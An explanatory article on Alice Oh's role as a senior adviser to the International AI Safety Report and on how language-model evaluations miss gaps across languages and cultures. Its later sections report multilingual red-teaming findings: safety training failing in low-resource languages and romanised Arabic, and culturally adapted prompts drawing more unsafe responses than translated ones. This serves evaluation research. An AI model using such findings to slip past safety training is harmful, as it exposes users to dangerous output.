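# Alice Oh as Senior Adviser to the International AI Safety Report

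## The report and the role of its senior advisers

The International AI Safety Report synthesizes research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It covers what these systems can do, what risks come with them and how people can manage those risks, but makes no policy recommendations. The project began in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. It was first called the "State of the Science" report, the name used in *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, an announcement from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

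An interim edition appeared in May 2024, in time for a second summit, in Seoul. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) describes the report as inspired by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which produces similar assessments of climate science. Bengio then concluded that a yearly publication could not keep pace with the field, and two shorter Key Updates came out in October and November 2025. The second full edition came out in February 2026. On 3 February, Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presented it as the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date.

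Alice Oh (오혜연, Oh Hye-yeon) is a professor in the School of Computing at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. On her website, Oh also lists a joint appointment in KAIST's Graduate School of AI and the directorship of KAIST's MARS AI Research Center. She received her doctorate from MIT in 2008 and joined KAIST the same year, according to a Tokyo Forum speaker profile, *OH Alice* (2021). She was a visiting scholar at Harvard in 2013–14, according to an older profile on the OECD's AI website, *Alice Hae Yun Oh*. Her earlier work was in computational social science, which at the time meant studying how people and groups behave by analysing large amounts of social-media data. Her research has since moved towards natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and her recent papers include several tests of how language models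 handle Korean, Bengali, Indonesian and other languages.

She has also helped run the conferences where much of this research appears. She was program chair of ICLR in 2021 and NeurIPS in 2022, two of the main machine learning conferences, and general chair of NeurIPS in 2023. In 2022 she was also general chair of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. She has been president of SIGDAT, which oversees EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing.

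### What the procedures provide

The British government published the project's principles and procedures on 1 February 2024, before the first edition appeared. Under paragraph 19 of the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair appoints the senior advisers, experts who give "direction, advice, and support" to the people drafting the report. Under paragraph 20, the advisers' names are public and they share credit for the report with the writers. For example, the byline on Carnegie's web page for the 2026 edition names two people, Singer and Munga, one from the writing group and the other a senior adviser.

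The procedures do not define the role any further. They set no number of advisers, term of office or minimum number of meetings, and they give advisers no vote.

The writing group drafts the report. The Chair also appoints its members, following the same principles, which call for a broad range of views and diverse backgrounds. Each government that attended the Bletchley summit nominates one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, as do the EU, the UN and, since the 2025 edition, the OECD. The Panel meets at least twice while a report is being prepared and comments on drafts. Bengio, as Chair, makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and content, including its final wording. Advisers could therefore press the writers for changes, but even together they could not require the report to include or omit a sentence.

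How much the advisers did in practice is harder to establish. For the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), Bengio restricted input to the writers, the senior advisers and outside experts whose help the team needed on particular sections. He excluded company representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. In his foreword, he thanked the writers and senior advisers together as his team, and thanked the Panel separately for its comments. This suggests that in 2024 the advisers were fairly closely involved in writing the text.

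The group of reviewers had grown by the following January, when *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) acknowledged 19 civil society bodies and 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The contributor lists in both editions give each adviser's name and institution without indicating which sections that person worked on.

The 2026 edition describes the process more fully (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts, and the team then sends a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers and the Chair consider the comments and incorporate them where they think it appropriate. This reviewing role sounds narrower than the "direction" described in 2024, though only the description may have changed, not the work. The 2024 procedures applied to both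 iterations of the first report, and so to both of Oh's editions, and the government intended to review them before any further iteration. The update log on the web page that carries them, the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), records a new list of Panel members in July 2025 but no revised procedures.

### South Korea's nominee

The Chair appointed Oh as a senior adviser, and she did not represent the South Korean government. The country's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel in both 2024 and 2025 was Kyoung Mu Lee, of the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering at Seoul National University.

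The contributor list in the 2025 edition names 96 people: 33 Panel members, 32 senior advisers, 28 members of the writing group, a lead writer, a scientific lead and the Chair. Only the 33 Panel members were nominees of governments and international bodies, and Oh was among the other 63. Public descriptions of the project do not make this distinction clear. Mila's launch announcement presented all 96 experts as nominees, and a Korean-language slide from the Korea AI Safety Institute likewise describes an advisory group of 96 experts from some 30 countries, with Lee as the only Korean named.

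The Chair and the Secretariat, the project's administrative staff, try to bring the Panel to a consensus, and the Chair decides if they fail. Under paragraph 33 of the procedures, Panel members who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK Government did not offer the senior advisers this right.

Only Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, Ireland's nominee, used the option in the interim edition, and both entries under "Differing views" are his. He objected that the general tone was excessively negative and might lead readers to conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the circulation of information, and called the lack of attention to human-rights assessments a significant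 omission. The 2025 edition's table of contents lists no "Differing views" section.

Advisers who disagreed with a passage could argue with the writers or object in public, but under the procedures they could not record their disagreement in the report itself. The lack of a written dissent from Oh is therefore not evidence that she agreed with everything in the report.

### The adviser lists, 2024 to 2026

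Oh's name is in the first two editions and in nothing published since.

| Publication | Date | Senior advisers | Oh listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim edition | May 2024 | 26 | Yes |
| First full edition | January 2025 | 32 | Yes |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | 23 | No |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | 23 | No |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | 24 | No |

The group mostly grew between the interim and first full editions. Paul Christiano, who had moved to the US AI Safety Institute, was no longer listed, and seven people joined, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Turnover was larger between January and October 2025. The First Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), names 23 advisers, and nine from the January list are absent: Olubayo Adekanmbi, David Dalrymple, Edward Felten,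 Pascale Fung, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, Andreas Krause, Percy Liang, Dawn Song and Oh. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) has the same list. None of the nine returned for the 2026 edition, and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University was the only new adviser.

A note in the January 2025 list partly explains two of these departures by recording that Adekanmbi and Fung had contributed before taking up roles at EqualyzAI and Meta respectively. The list has no such note for Oh or the other six, and the contributors page of the 2026 edition gives no reasons. It is unclear whether the advisers withdrew or the Chair did not reappoint them.

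After Oh's name disappeared from the list of senior advisers, nobody on it had a Korean affiliation, but Korea stayed involved in the report. Bengio and colleagues include Korea among the countries with a nominee on the 2026 Panel, and two Korean companies, Naver and LG AI Research, reviewed the 2026 edition. In May 2026 the British Embassy in Seoul hosted a discussion of that edition, where the head of the Korea AI Safety Institute announced a Korean edition that would add 26 domestic cases. KDI, a Korean research institute that helped organise the event, does not name Oh as a speaker in its account, *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026).

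### The disclaimer

A disclaimer near the front of each edition limits what readers can infer from these lists about any individual's views. In the 2024 and 2025 editions, it states that the text "does not represent" the opinions of Bengio, of any one writer or adviser, or of the governments backing the project. From the Second Key Update onwards, the wording softens slightly to "does not necessarily represent".

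Under the rule on shared credit, Oh has a share of the credit for the 2024 and 2025 editions as wholes, but nobody can cite a sentence from either one as her opinion. This caution matters most for the passages on bias and the uneven coverage of languages and cultures, which appear in both editions and are close enough to her own research that a reader who knows her papers might credit her with their inclusion. She may have commented on them, but the contributor lists do not link her to any passage, and the Chair is responsible for the text.

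No public statement by Oh about the report has been found in English or Korean. Her public comments on testing AI systems concern her own work. For instance, *AI progresses, but old gender biases about mothers and fathers remain* (Kim, 2025), published in the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun in August 2025, covers a conference talk she gave. Her team had given GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the case of a judge whose child falls ill. The model put the job first in every test run when the judge was the father, but was more likely to put the family first when the judge was the mother. Oh told the newspaper that she did not know exactly how companies test for gender bias, but that most of the known tests used multiple-choice questions. The article does not mention the International AI Safety Report.

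### The narrower scope of 2026

The report's scope narrowed after Oh's time as an adviser. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In a footnote, they acknowledge that this scope is narrower than in 2025, when the report also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2025 part on systemic risks had six sections: labour markets, the global divide in AI research and development, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. In 2026 it has two, on labour markets and human autonomy. The 2026 edition also drops the section on bias, which was listed under malfunctions in 2025.

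Bengio writes in the foreword that he narrowed the report after extensive consultation. He reasons that rigorous analysis is especially useful at the frontier, where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report complements other efforts, including the UN's new scientific panel on AI. He does not name the people he consulted, and no source connects the decision with the turnover among the advisers. As a result of the change, only the interim and 2025 editions, the two that Oh advised on, have sections devoted to bias and to global inequality in AI.

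## Limits of evaluations across languages and cultures, as the report describes them

Much of the report's material on language and culture is in the sections on bias in the interim and 2025 editions. The rest is in the chapters on capabilities and testing, and some of it remains in the 2026 edition, which has a narrower scope. Most of these passages concern evaluations, the systematic tests that developers and researchers use to learn what an AI system can do and how it behaves. The most common kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

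### From the interim edition to 2026

In section 3.2.2 of the interim edition, Bengio and the writing group describe two ways a benchmark can mislead. It can measure poorly, for example because it has too few questions or some of its official answers are wrong. It can also accurately test something that differs from what people use the system for. Cultural bias is mainly a problem of the second kind, and the writers warn that benchmarks of supposedly "general" performance often disguise biases in cultural representation. The people who supply a benchmark's correct answers also disagree, partly because their cultures and values differ.

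The International AI Safety Report also states in section 3.4 that language models differ in safety as well as capability from one language to another, and that researchers find it hard to test them thoroughly across languages. In section 4.2.2, on bias and underrepresentation, the report attributes the problem to training data, which is overwhelmingly in English. It states that this imbalance has led to "major disparities in the safety and reliability" of AI systems in different societies.

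The 2025 edition is more cautious about that consequence and more specific about tests. In section 2.2.2, Bengio and the writing group again describe the training data as overwhelmingly English and Western, but write only that such gaps can lead to failures. They also discuss MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used benchmark of undergraduate-level knowledge in subjects from chemistry to law. They call it "US-centric", note that some of its questions are trivial or wrong, and conclude that extending evaluation to non-Western contexts will take significant research.

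Elsewhere, the 2025 edition uses MMLU without that warning. One chart compares the prices of models with similar MMLU scores to show how much cheaper language models have become, and the report also cites MMLU when discussing how models improve with size. A US-centric test may be good enough for comparing the prices of two models if it inflates both scores equally. It is a weaker basis for judging how well either model would serve someone in Jakarta or Addis Ababa.

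The other remarks on language and culture in the 2025 report are brief. Section 1.2 says that advanced models can hold conversations in a variety of languages, but does not compare the quality. Later sections note that models struggle to adapt to cultures with little presence in the training data, and that safety training can fail when a user writes in a language that was rare in that data. Section 3.3, on risk assessment, warns that evaluators from similar backgrounds may all miss the same examples of toxic content or misinformation, and that their mistakes then become part of the benchmark.

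In the 2026 edition, the chapter on capabilities keeps a one-paragraph subsection on uneven performance across languages and cultures, a sentence in its summary, and an entry in a table of things that most experts agree AI cannot yet do. The entry is performing as well in languages with far less digital presence than English. The subsection has more figures than the earlier editions. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 83 languages that found substantially lower performance in those with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources. They also report that models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia, a result from BLEnD, a benchmark that Oh co-authored. They add that a model asked to recommend restaurants may leave out those in poorer districts, and that models recall facts about lower-income countries less accurately.

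That paragraph also retains the criticism of benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues describe them as "heavily skewed toward English", which leaves low-resource languages (those with little digital text) under-studied. A page later, they explain that benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance because some models have already been trained on the test questions and because laboratory conditions are artificial, but they do not mention language.

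### Four kinds of bias

The 2025 edition includes a table of nine kinds of bias, arranged by the stage of development at which each arises. Four of them directly concern language and culture, and they are easy to confuse because all four can lead to the complaint that a model works badly for people outside the West.

| Bias | Where it arises | What goes wrong | Example in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
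| Selection bias | Data collection | The data include only certain types of material or contexts | Language datasets that leave out non-Western languages |
| Labeller bias | Data annotation | Annotators' backgrounds affect how they classify the data | Annotators mark the speech of poorer people as unprofessional |
| Contextual bias | Deployment | People use the model in a setting unlike the one its data came from | An English-only model misinterprets users in a multilingual setting |
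| Benchmark bias | Evaluation | The test favours certain groups or bodies of knowledge | Developers test mainly on US-centric datasets, and the models do poorly elsewhere |

In another example in the same section, Bengio and the writing group illustrate these kinds of bias with a hypothetical model meant to support expectant mothers in rural Malawi but trained on data from mothers in urban Canada. If the data contained almost no Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, that would be selection bias. If annotators who did not know local expressions marked ordinary Malawian descriptions of symptoms as unclear, that would be labeller bias. Contextual bias would arise if a clinic in Malawi adopted a model built for Canadian hospitals, as can easily happen in low- and middle-income countries that rely on models from abroad. If the developer tested the model only on questions from Canadian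 medical practice, the resulting good score would reflect benchmark bias.

The first three make the model worse for the mothers. Benchmark bias doesn't change the model, but it prevents the developer from noticing the problem. It also hides improvements. A developer who added a lot of Chichewa text to the training data would see no gain on the Canadian test, and might reasonably conclude the effort was wasted.

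### From biased tests to safety claims

Taken together, these passages support an argument about safety, although the writers do not set it out in steps:

1. Researchers and developers build most tests in English, and often from knowledge particular to the United States.
2. Scores on those tests do not reliably carry over to people who use other languages or live in other cultures.
3. A safety claim that rests on those tests therefore covers only some of the system's users.

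A model that passed its tests in English may also be safe in Khmer, but the English results are not enough to show it.

Adding some questions in other languages does not solve the problem if developers publish only an average. On a hypothetical benchmark with 900 questions in English and 100 in other languages, a model that answered 90% of the English questions and 50% of the others correctly would score 86% overall (810 + 50 = 860 out of 1,000). Readers who saw only that score would not know that the model got half the non-English questions wrong. Even if it got all 100 wrong, it would still score 81%.

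The weighting also affects which improvements raise the overall score most. In this example, raising the English score from 90% to 95% adds 45 correct answers. To add as many in the other languages, the developer would have to raise the score there from 50% to 95%.

Giving every language equal weight helps, but the average can still hide a failure in one language. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) took published harmlessness scores for chatbots in ten languages (higher is safer) and added each model's worst result. ChatGPT had the best average, 85.6, ahead of 82.2 for Google's PaLM-2. But ChatGPT's lowest score was 62.6, in Bengali, while PaLM-2's lowest was 70.1, so which model looks safer depends on whether a buyer compares averages or worst scores. Vicuna, an open chatbot, scored 94.0 in English, 69.3 on average and 18.4 in Bengali. These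 models date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current products, but any average can hide a low score in the same way. Yong and colleagues recommend that developers report the worst language's score alongside the average.

### How much safety research is in English

The same paper provides the most direct evidence for the first premise. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained the word "safe" or "safety". All came from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly body for research on language technology. The team classified the papers by hand and discarded the 28% that were not about the safety of language models.

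English appeared in the remaining papers nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Most other languages appeared mainly in studies that covered many at once, which leaves little room to examine any of them closely. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in only one paper, alongside about 30 other languages. Every paper on languages other than English named the languages it studied, but 50.6% of the English-only papers did not. Readers of those papers could easily take the findings to apply to language models in general.

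Yong and colleagues describe the gap as widening, which is true of the number of papers. English-only papers outnumbered the rest by five in 2020 (6 to 1) and by 83 in 2024 (118 to 35). But the share of papers that included other languages was about 23% in both 2023 and 2024. The field was growing very quickly, and research on other languages was growing at about the same rate.

The review is limited as evidence about testing because it counts papers rather than tests, and it leaves out the big machine learning conferences and the private testing companies do before a release. The team chose ACL venues because it expected them to be the most linguistically diverse, so the imbalance may be greater elsewhere. Yong and colleagues also looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard where users vote for the better answer. Of the 24 with published system reports, 20 supported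 a wide range of languages, but only five reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Some developers may have done such work without publishing it, but outsiders cannot rely on tests they do not know about.

### Whether translation is enough

Researchers usually test safety in other languages by translating existing English tests. This assumes that a harmful request stays equally realistic and equally harmful in another language, which is often doubtful. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in parts of South-East Asia is an insult for a person of Asian descent who seems to have adopted Western values. A list of offensive English words would be unlikely to include it. Translated tests also miss some of the ways people write. Yong and colleagues cite research in which language models behaved safely in standard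 Arabic script but failed when the same language was written in Latin letters, as many Arabic speakers write it online.

Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) tested the assumption directly in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*. They took English red-teaming prompts from existing datasets and made two versions of each in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. One was a plain translation, and the other kept the intent of the request but replaced its details with material from local news, law and online communities. This gave 500 matched pairs per language, covering 12 categories of harm. The team gave all the prompts to four open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge whether each response was unsafe.

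| Language | Unsafe responses, translated tests | Unsafe responses, adapted tests | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | +9.1 |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | +7.9 |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | +11.8 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | +8.5 |

These figures are averages over the four models. The adapted tests drew more unsafe responses than the translated tests in all 16 combinations of language and model. The difference averaged 9.3 points and ranged from 2.6 to 18.6. The adapted tests also drew more in 44 of the 48 combinations of language and category of harm. In the other four, the translated tests drew more, so a translated test can overstate a risk as well as understate it. The clearest case was misinformation in Korean, where the difference was 15.5 points.

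The result is impressively consistent, but its cause is less certain. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference solely to cultural context. However, they also rated the adapted prompts as more plausible and a closer fit to their category of harm, and either could make a prompt more effective. Experts checked the adapted prompts for naturalness, while Choi and colleagues describe no such check on the translations. The experiment shows that translated tests missed failures that a more careful test found, but it does not establish how much of the difference is due to culture. The models were also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages should not be applied to the leading commercial systems.

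### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The strongest reason to doubt the second premise is how much models have improved. The study of 83 languages and the comparison of the United States with Ethiopia both appeared in 2024, so neither describes the systems in use at the end of 2026. Even in the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list fluent conversation in many languages among the things most experts agree AI can do. If a model handles Khmer as well as it handles English, a Khmer speaker may learn a good deal from an English test.

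It is hard to say how far this has happened, because the 2026 edition's paragraph on languages gives no figures over time. One study it cites found that models reason more effectively in high-resource languages, so the recent progress in reasoning may instead have widened the gap.

In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, three of the four models gave unsafe responses to the translated tests far more often in Khmer than in Japanese, and more often than in Korean. The encouraging exception was Google's Gemma 3, the newest of the four, which gave unsafe responses 15.6% of the time in Khmer and 19.6% in Korean. By that measure, a developer can evidently build even a small model that is no less safe in a low-resource language. On the adapted tests, Gemma 3 still did about as well in Khmer as in Korean, but its rate of unsafe responses rose to about 34% in both, so the translated tests had missed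 roughly half of the problem in each language.

Further progress of this kind would make it more likely that a model that does well on English tests is also safe in other languages. Developers would still need tests in those languages, written with local knowledge, to find out whether it is.

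## What Oh's research measures about language and culture

Oh and her co-authors have built several tests of this kind and published them as academic research, separately from her work as an adviser. Most measure whether models know how people live in different places or how well they handle the languages spoken there, and only a few come close to measuring safety.

### BLEnD

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed to test everyday knowledge, such as what people eat on their birthdays or which sports children play at school. Locals know these things but rarely write them down online, so they may be missing from the web text used to train models. The benchmark has about 52,600 question-answer pairs on 16 countries or regions, in 13 languages. It treats North and South Korea separately and includes the subnational regions of West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria.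 Oh is the last-named author, usually a senior researcher's position in this field.

The number of distinct questions is much smaller. Native speakers from each place proposed questions on food, sports, family, education, holidays and working life. After removing duplicates and questions that applied to only one country, the team had 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They filled in the name of each place and translated the questions into its language. This gave 15,000 questions in total. The United States and the United Kingdom have 500 each, and every other place has 1,000, half of them in English. The other 37,557 items are multiple-choice questions in English, and many repeat the same question with different wrong options.

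Five people from each place answered each question. They had lived there for more than half their lives, with some exceptions for North Korea. They could give up to three short answers and were not allowed to use search engines or AI. Reviewers then removed answers based on a misunderstanding of the question, merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep", and counted how many people had given each answer.

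One question is about the most popular indoor sport. All five American annotators named basketball, and one also named hockey. In Azerbaijan, three named chess and one named basketball. In Ethiopia, three did not know and one named boxing. In the short-answer test, a response is correct if it contains any answer that an annotator gave, so for Azerbaijan "basketball" scores the same as "chess", and "football" scores nothing. Myung and colleagues ignore questions that three or more annotators could not answer, so the Ethiopian version does not count. A model's score for a place is the percentage of the remaining questions it gets right, averaged over two prompts. One prompt is the question alone, and the other adds an instruction to answer as a person from that place.

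In the multiple-choice test, only the most common answer is correct, and the wrong options are mostly answers from other places. For Azerbaijan, the correct option would be chess, and the wrong ones might include badminton, the top answer in Indonesia. Basketball could not be a wrong option because an Azerbaijani annotator had named it.

### The gaps BLEnD found

Myung and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On the short-answer questions, the models averaged 79% for the United States in English and 12% for Ethiopia in Amharic. The 2026 edition reports both figures, so it draws on Oh's research. The interim edition could not have cited BLEnD, which appeared a month later.

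The 79% and 12% figures are for different countries and different languages. Myung and colleagues also asked the questions about Ethiopia in English, which helps separate the effect of language from that of country. The table gives short-answer scores for two of the strongest models they tested.

| Place and local language | GPT-4, local language | GPT-4, English | Claude 3 Opus, local language | Claude 3 Opus, English |
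|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (English) | 83% | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| South Korea (Korean) | 81% | 70% | 79% | 64% |
| North Korea (Korean) | 49% | 47% | 55% | 42% |
| Azerbaijan (Azerbaijani) | 62% | 65% | 70% | 61% |
| West Java (Sundanese) | 56% | 56% | 57% | 51% |
| Assam (Assamese) | 49% | 54% | 52% | 49% |
| Northern Nigeria (Hausa) | 46% | 38% | 46% | 35% |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 26% | 46% | 35% | 41% |

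GPT-4 scored 57 points lower on questions about Ethiopia than on questions about the United States when the Ethiopian questions were in Amharic, and 37 points lower when they were in English. Language therefore accounted for roughly a third of the gap. It made a much bigger difference for weaker models. GPT-3.5 got 4% of the Ethiopian questions right in Amharic and 40% in English, so it evidently had some of the knowledge but could rarely use it in Amharic.

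Myung and colleagues conclude that models do better in English than in the local language when that language has few digital resources. This was true on average, but Claude 3 Opus did better in the local language for all of the five lowest-resource languages except Amharic. The advantage of English may therefore have reflected a weakness in the models of that time, which was already shrinking as models improved.

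The scoring might also explain some of the gap, but it cannot be the main reason. Annotators gave an average of 4.4 different answers per question for the United States and 2.6 for Ethiopia, so a model had more ways to be right about the United States. But GPT-4 scored 81% on South Korea, which had only 2.8 answers per question, and 49% on Assam, which had the most, at 4.7.

The team also had people review a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers. The reviewers judged 48% of those about Ethiopia to be stereotypical. For West Java, the model frequently answered food questions with *seblak*, a famous local dish, whatever the question. It invented a basketball star for Azerbaijan, and many of its answers about North Korea described South Korea instead. A user who does not know the place could easily believe such answers.

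### The 2026 extension

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 pairs of language and culture, including Basque, Irish, Moroccan Arabic and Sri Lankan Tamil. SemEval is a series of workshops where organisers set tasks and research teams compete to build the best system for each one. Oh co-organised this task, and 62 teams made final submissions.

On the new multiple-choice questions, the best team averaged 94.8%. Its system had three copies of a model debate the questions on which its first answers seemed unreliable. A baseline that just asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the questions scored 92.7%. Those scores leave little room for improvement, but the questions were in English and the systems only had to choose the right answer from a list.

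The short-answer questions were much harder. The best team averaged 59.5%, the same as the GPT-4.1 baseline, even though it used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and gave it relevant documents. GPT-4.1 scored 85% on Singapore in English, but 41% on Ireland in Irish, 31% on Morocco in Arabic and 39% on Sri Lanka in Tamil. It scored 65% on Singapore in Tamil, so a good score in a language for one country does not guarantee a good score for another country where it is spoken.

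A related benchmark, *North or South?* (2026), by Oh and three colleagues, compares the two Koreas in more detail, with 1,765 questions on North Korean language, society and knowledge. According to the abstract on Oh's ACL Anthology author page, recent models did only slightly worse when the input was in North Korean language, but they had more trouble taking a North Korean social perspective, and their specialist knowledge of the country was severely limited.

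The SemEval scores are harder to interpret partly because the original BLEnD answers have been public since 2024. On those older questions, the best short-answer team scored 100% for China in Chinese and 98% for Ethiopia in Amharic, far above its average on the new ones. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers had trained some models on BLEnD. A system that looks things up could also have found the published answers. Either way, those scores are poor evidence that models have learned about Ethiopia. Without documents to consult, GPT-4.1 got 35% of the same Amharic questions right, compared with 80% of those about the United States.

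The automatic scoring also marks some correct answers as wrong. It compares words after reducing them to a basic form, which works badly in languages where words take many forms. When one team had people check its system's Persian answers, the human checkers scored the system 18 points higher than the automatic scorer had. A low score in such a language may therefore be due partly to the scoring. Scoring by similarity of meaning would risk accepting wrong answers, because a croissant and a slice of cake are similar breakfasts but only one may be the local custom.

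### How much of MMLU is Western

BLEnD tests knowledge that standard benchmarks leave out. Oh also co-wrote *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) with 23 others. The study examined MMLU, a standard benchmark that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report calls US-centric. The researchers took 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 2,850 in total. At least three annotators read each question and decided whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English.

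By majority vote, 792 of the sampled MMLU questions, or 28%, required knowledge specific to a culture or region. Among those with a cultural label, 86.5% concerned Western culture, compared with 4% for South Asia and 1.1% for Africa. Of those with a regional label, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. In the humanities, 68% of questions required such knowledge, while almost no science questions did. The 28% is not quite the share for MMLU as a whole, because the sample weighted all subjects equally, while MMLU's subjects differ in size.

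The team then assembled versions of MMLU in 42 languages, with human translators checking or writing some of the translations. To find out whether the Western questions affect comparisons between models, they ranked 14 models on the full sample, then separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. Compared with the full-sample ranking, the culturally sensitive questions produced an average of 5.7 rank changes per language, adding up to 7.3 places, while the other questions produced 3.4 changes, adding up to 3.7 places. A buyer choosing between two closely matched models might therefore choose differently depending on which questions the developer reported.

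These shifts are fairly small, though, since most models that moved did so by only one or two places. Some of the difference is also to be expected from the design, because the culturally neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample and a ranking based on them will resemble the full ranking more closely. The two parts also cover different subjects. More than half of the culturally sensitive questions come from the humanities, while 45% of the others come from science and technology, so a model that is good at history but bad at physics would change rank even if culture made no difference. The shares of Western questions are firmer evidence of bias than the changes in rank.

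In the same study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored clearly higher on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones in Yoruba, a low-resource language. Singh and colleagues think this is because the models had learned much of their Yoruba from machine-translated text. If so, a developer who tests a model on machine translations will overestimate how well it understands Yoruba speakers.

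Improving the translation does not change the content of the questions. A question about American law is still about American law in Yoruba, and a model that answers it correctly may be unable to answer questions about Nigerian law. Singh and colleagues recommend that developers report scores on the culturally sensitive and neutral questions separately. This would show how much a model's score depends on knowledge of the West, but measuring knowledge of other places requires new questions.

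### Testing without an answer key

Writing those questions is slow, and most languages have no benchmark. *MUG-Eval* (2025), another project Oh worked on, tests how well models write in languages without annotated data. Two models solve a task together by communicating in the language, and their success rate indirectly measures how well they write it. If one model's Igbo is too poor to convey a clue, the other will probably fail to find the answer.

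This makes it practical to test many more languages, but only for basic competence. Two models may complete the task in faulty Igbo that would confuse a human reader. Success is also no evidence of knowledge about life in Igbo-speaking communities.

### Culture in every evaluation

*Culture is Everywhere* (2025), a position paper that Oh co-authored, argues that evaluation is "never culturally neutral". Every choice in designing a test, including the task and the scoring method, has cultural consequences, whether or not the designers notice. On this view, it is a mistake to treat culture as a separate subject that a benchmark of customs can cover. For example, MMLU's questions on moral scenarios look like a general test of moral judgement but tell the model to apply the moral standards of the United States.

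The argument also applies to question-and-answer benchmarks like BLEnD. Its designers removed questions that made sense in only one country so they could compare all 16 places on the same questions, but this also removed some of what is most distinctive about each place. The shared questions didn't always keep the same meaning, either. When the team asked about popular weekend activities for families with children, annotators in several countries mentioned going to the park. In Northern Nigeria, three said sweeping and one said washing, so a model that sensibly suggested a picnic would be marked wrong. These answers suggest that the Hausa translation had turned "activity" into something closer to "chore".

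*Culture is Everywhere* calls for researchers to make their own cultural position explicit, work with the communities affected and use richer, context-sensitive methods. This approach would catch problems such as the Hausa question, but it would be slower and make countries harder to compare. BLEnD's simple design made the gap between the United States and Ethiopia visible. It makes sense to use such a benchmark to find large gaps and then work with local people to learn what causes them.

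Some of Oh's 2026 work moves in this direction. *Not What, But How* examines how models frame answers to questions about culture, for example whether they generalise about a group or write as though they belonged to it. Another paper tests which language a model replies in when a user mixes Korean and English. Even leading models often replied in the wrong language. A model could answer every question about customs in BLEnD correctly and still do badly on either test.

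### Countries, customs and safety

An obvious objection to BLEnD is that a country is a poor stand-in for a culture. In eight of the 16 places, five people per place supplied all the answers. The five Ethiopians were all men, and four had master's degrees. The five Azerbaijanis were all under 30. Even among such small groups, the most common answer to a question got only 3.2 votes out of five on average. Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge that anthropologists define culture more broadly than by national borders, and say they used borders to keep the work feasible.

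The objection limits what the scores can show, but it does not make them meaningless. Answers overlapped most between Indonesia and West Java, the United States and the United Kingdom, and Spain and Mexico, as one would expect if the answers reflected real similarities in how people live. Five people per place are probably enough to detect a gap of 37 points, but they are too few to show that one model understands Ethiopia slightly better than another does, or that a model that does well on their answers will understand a farmer who speaks Oromo.

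A model's knowledge of customs is weaker evidence of how safely it behaves. A model may know what Ethiopians eat at Easter and still give dangerous medical advice in Amharic, or not know and still refuse to help someone build a weapon. A model that barely understands Amharic is likely to do badly on both customs and safety, but a low BLEnD score is only a reason to suspect a safety problem. The red-teaming experiment by Choi and colleagues is more direct evidence because it counted unsafe responses in four Asian languages.

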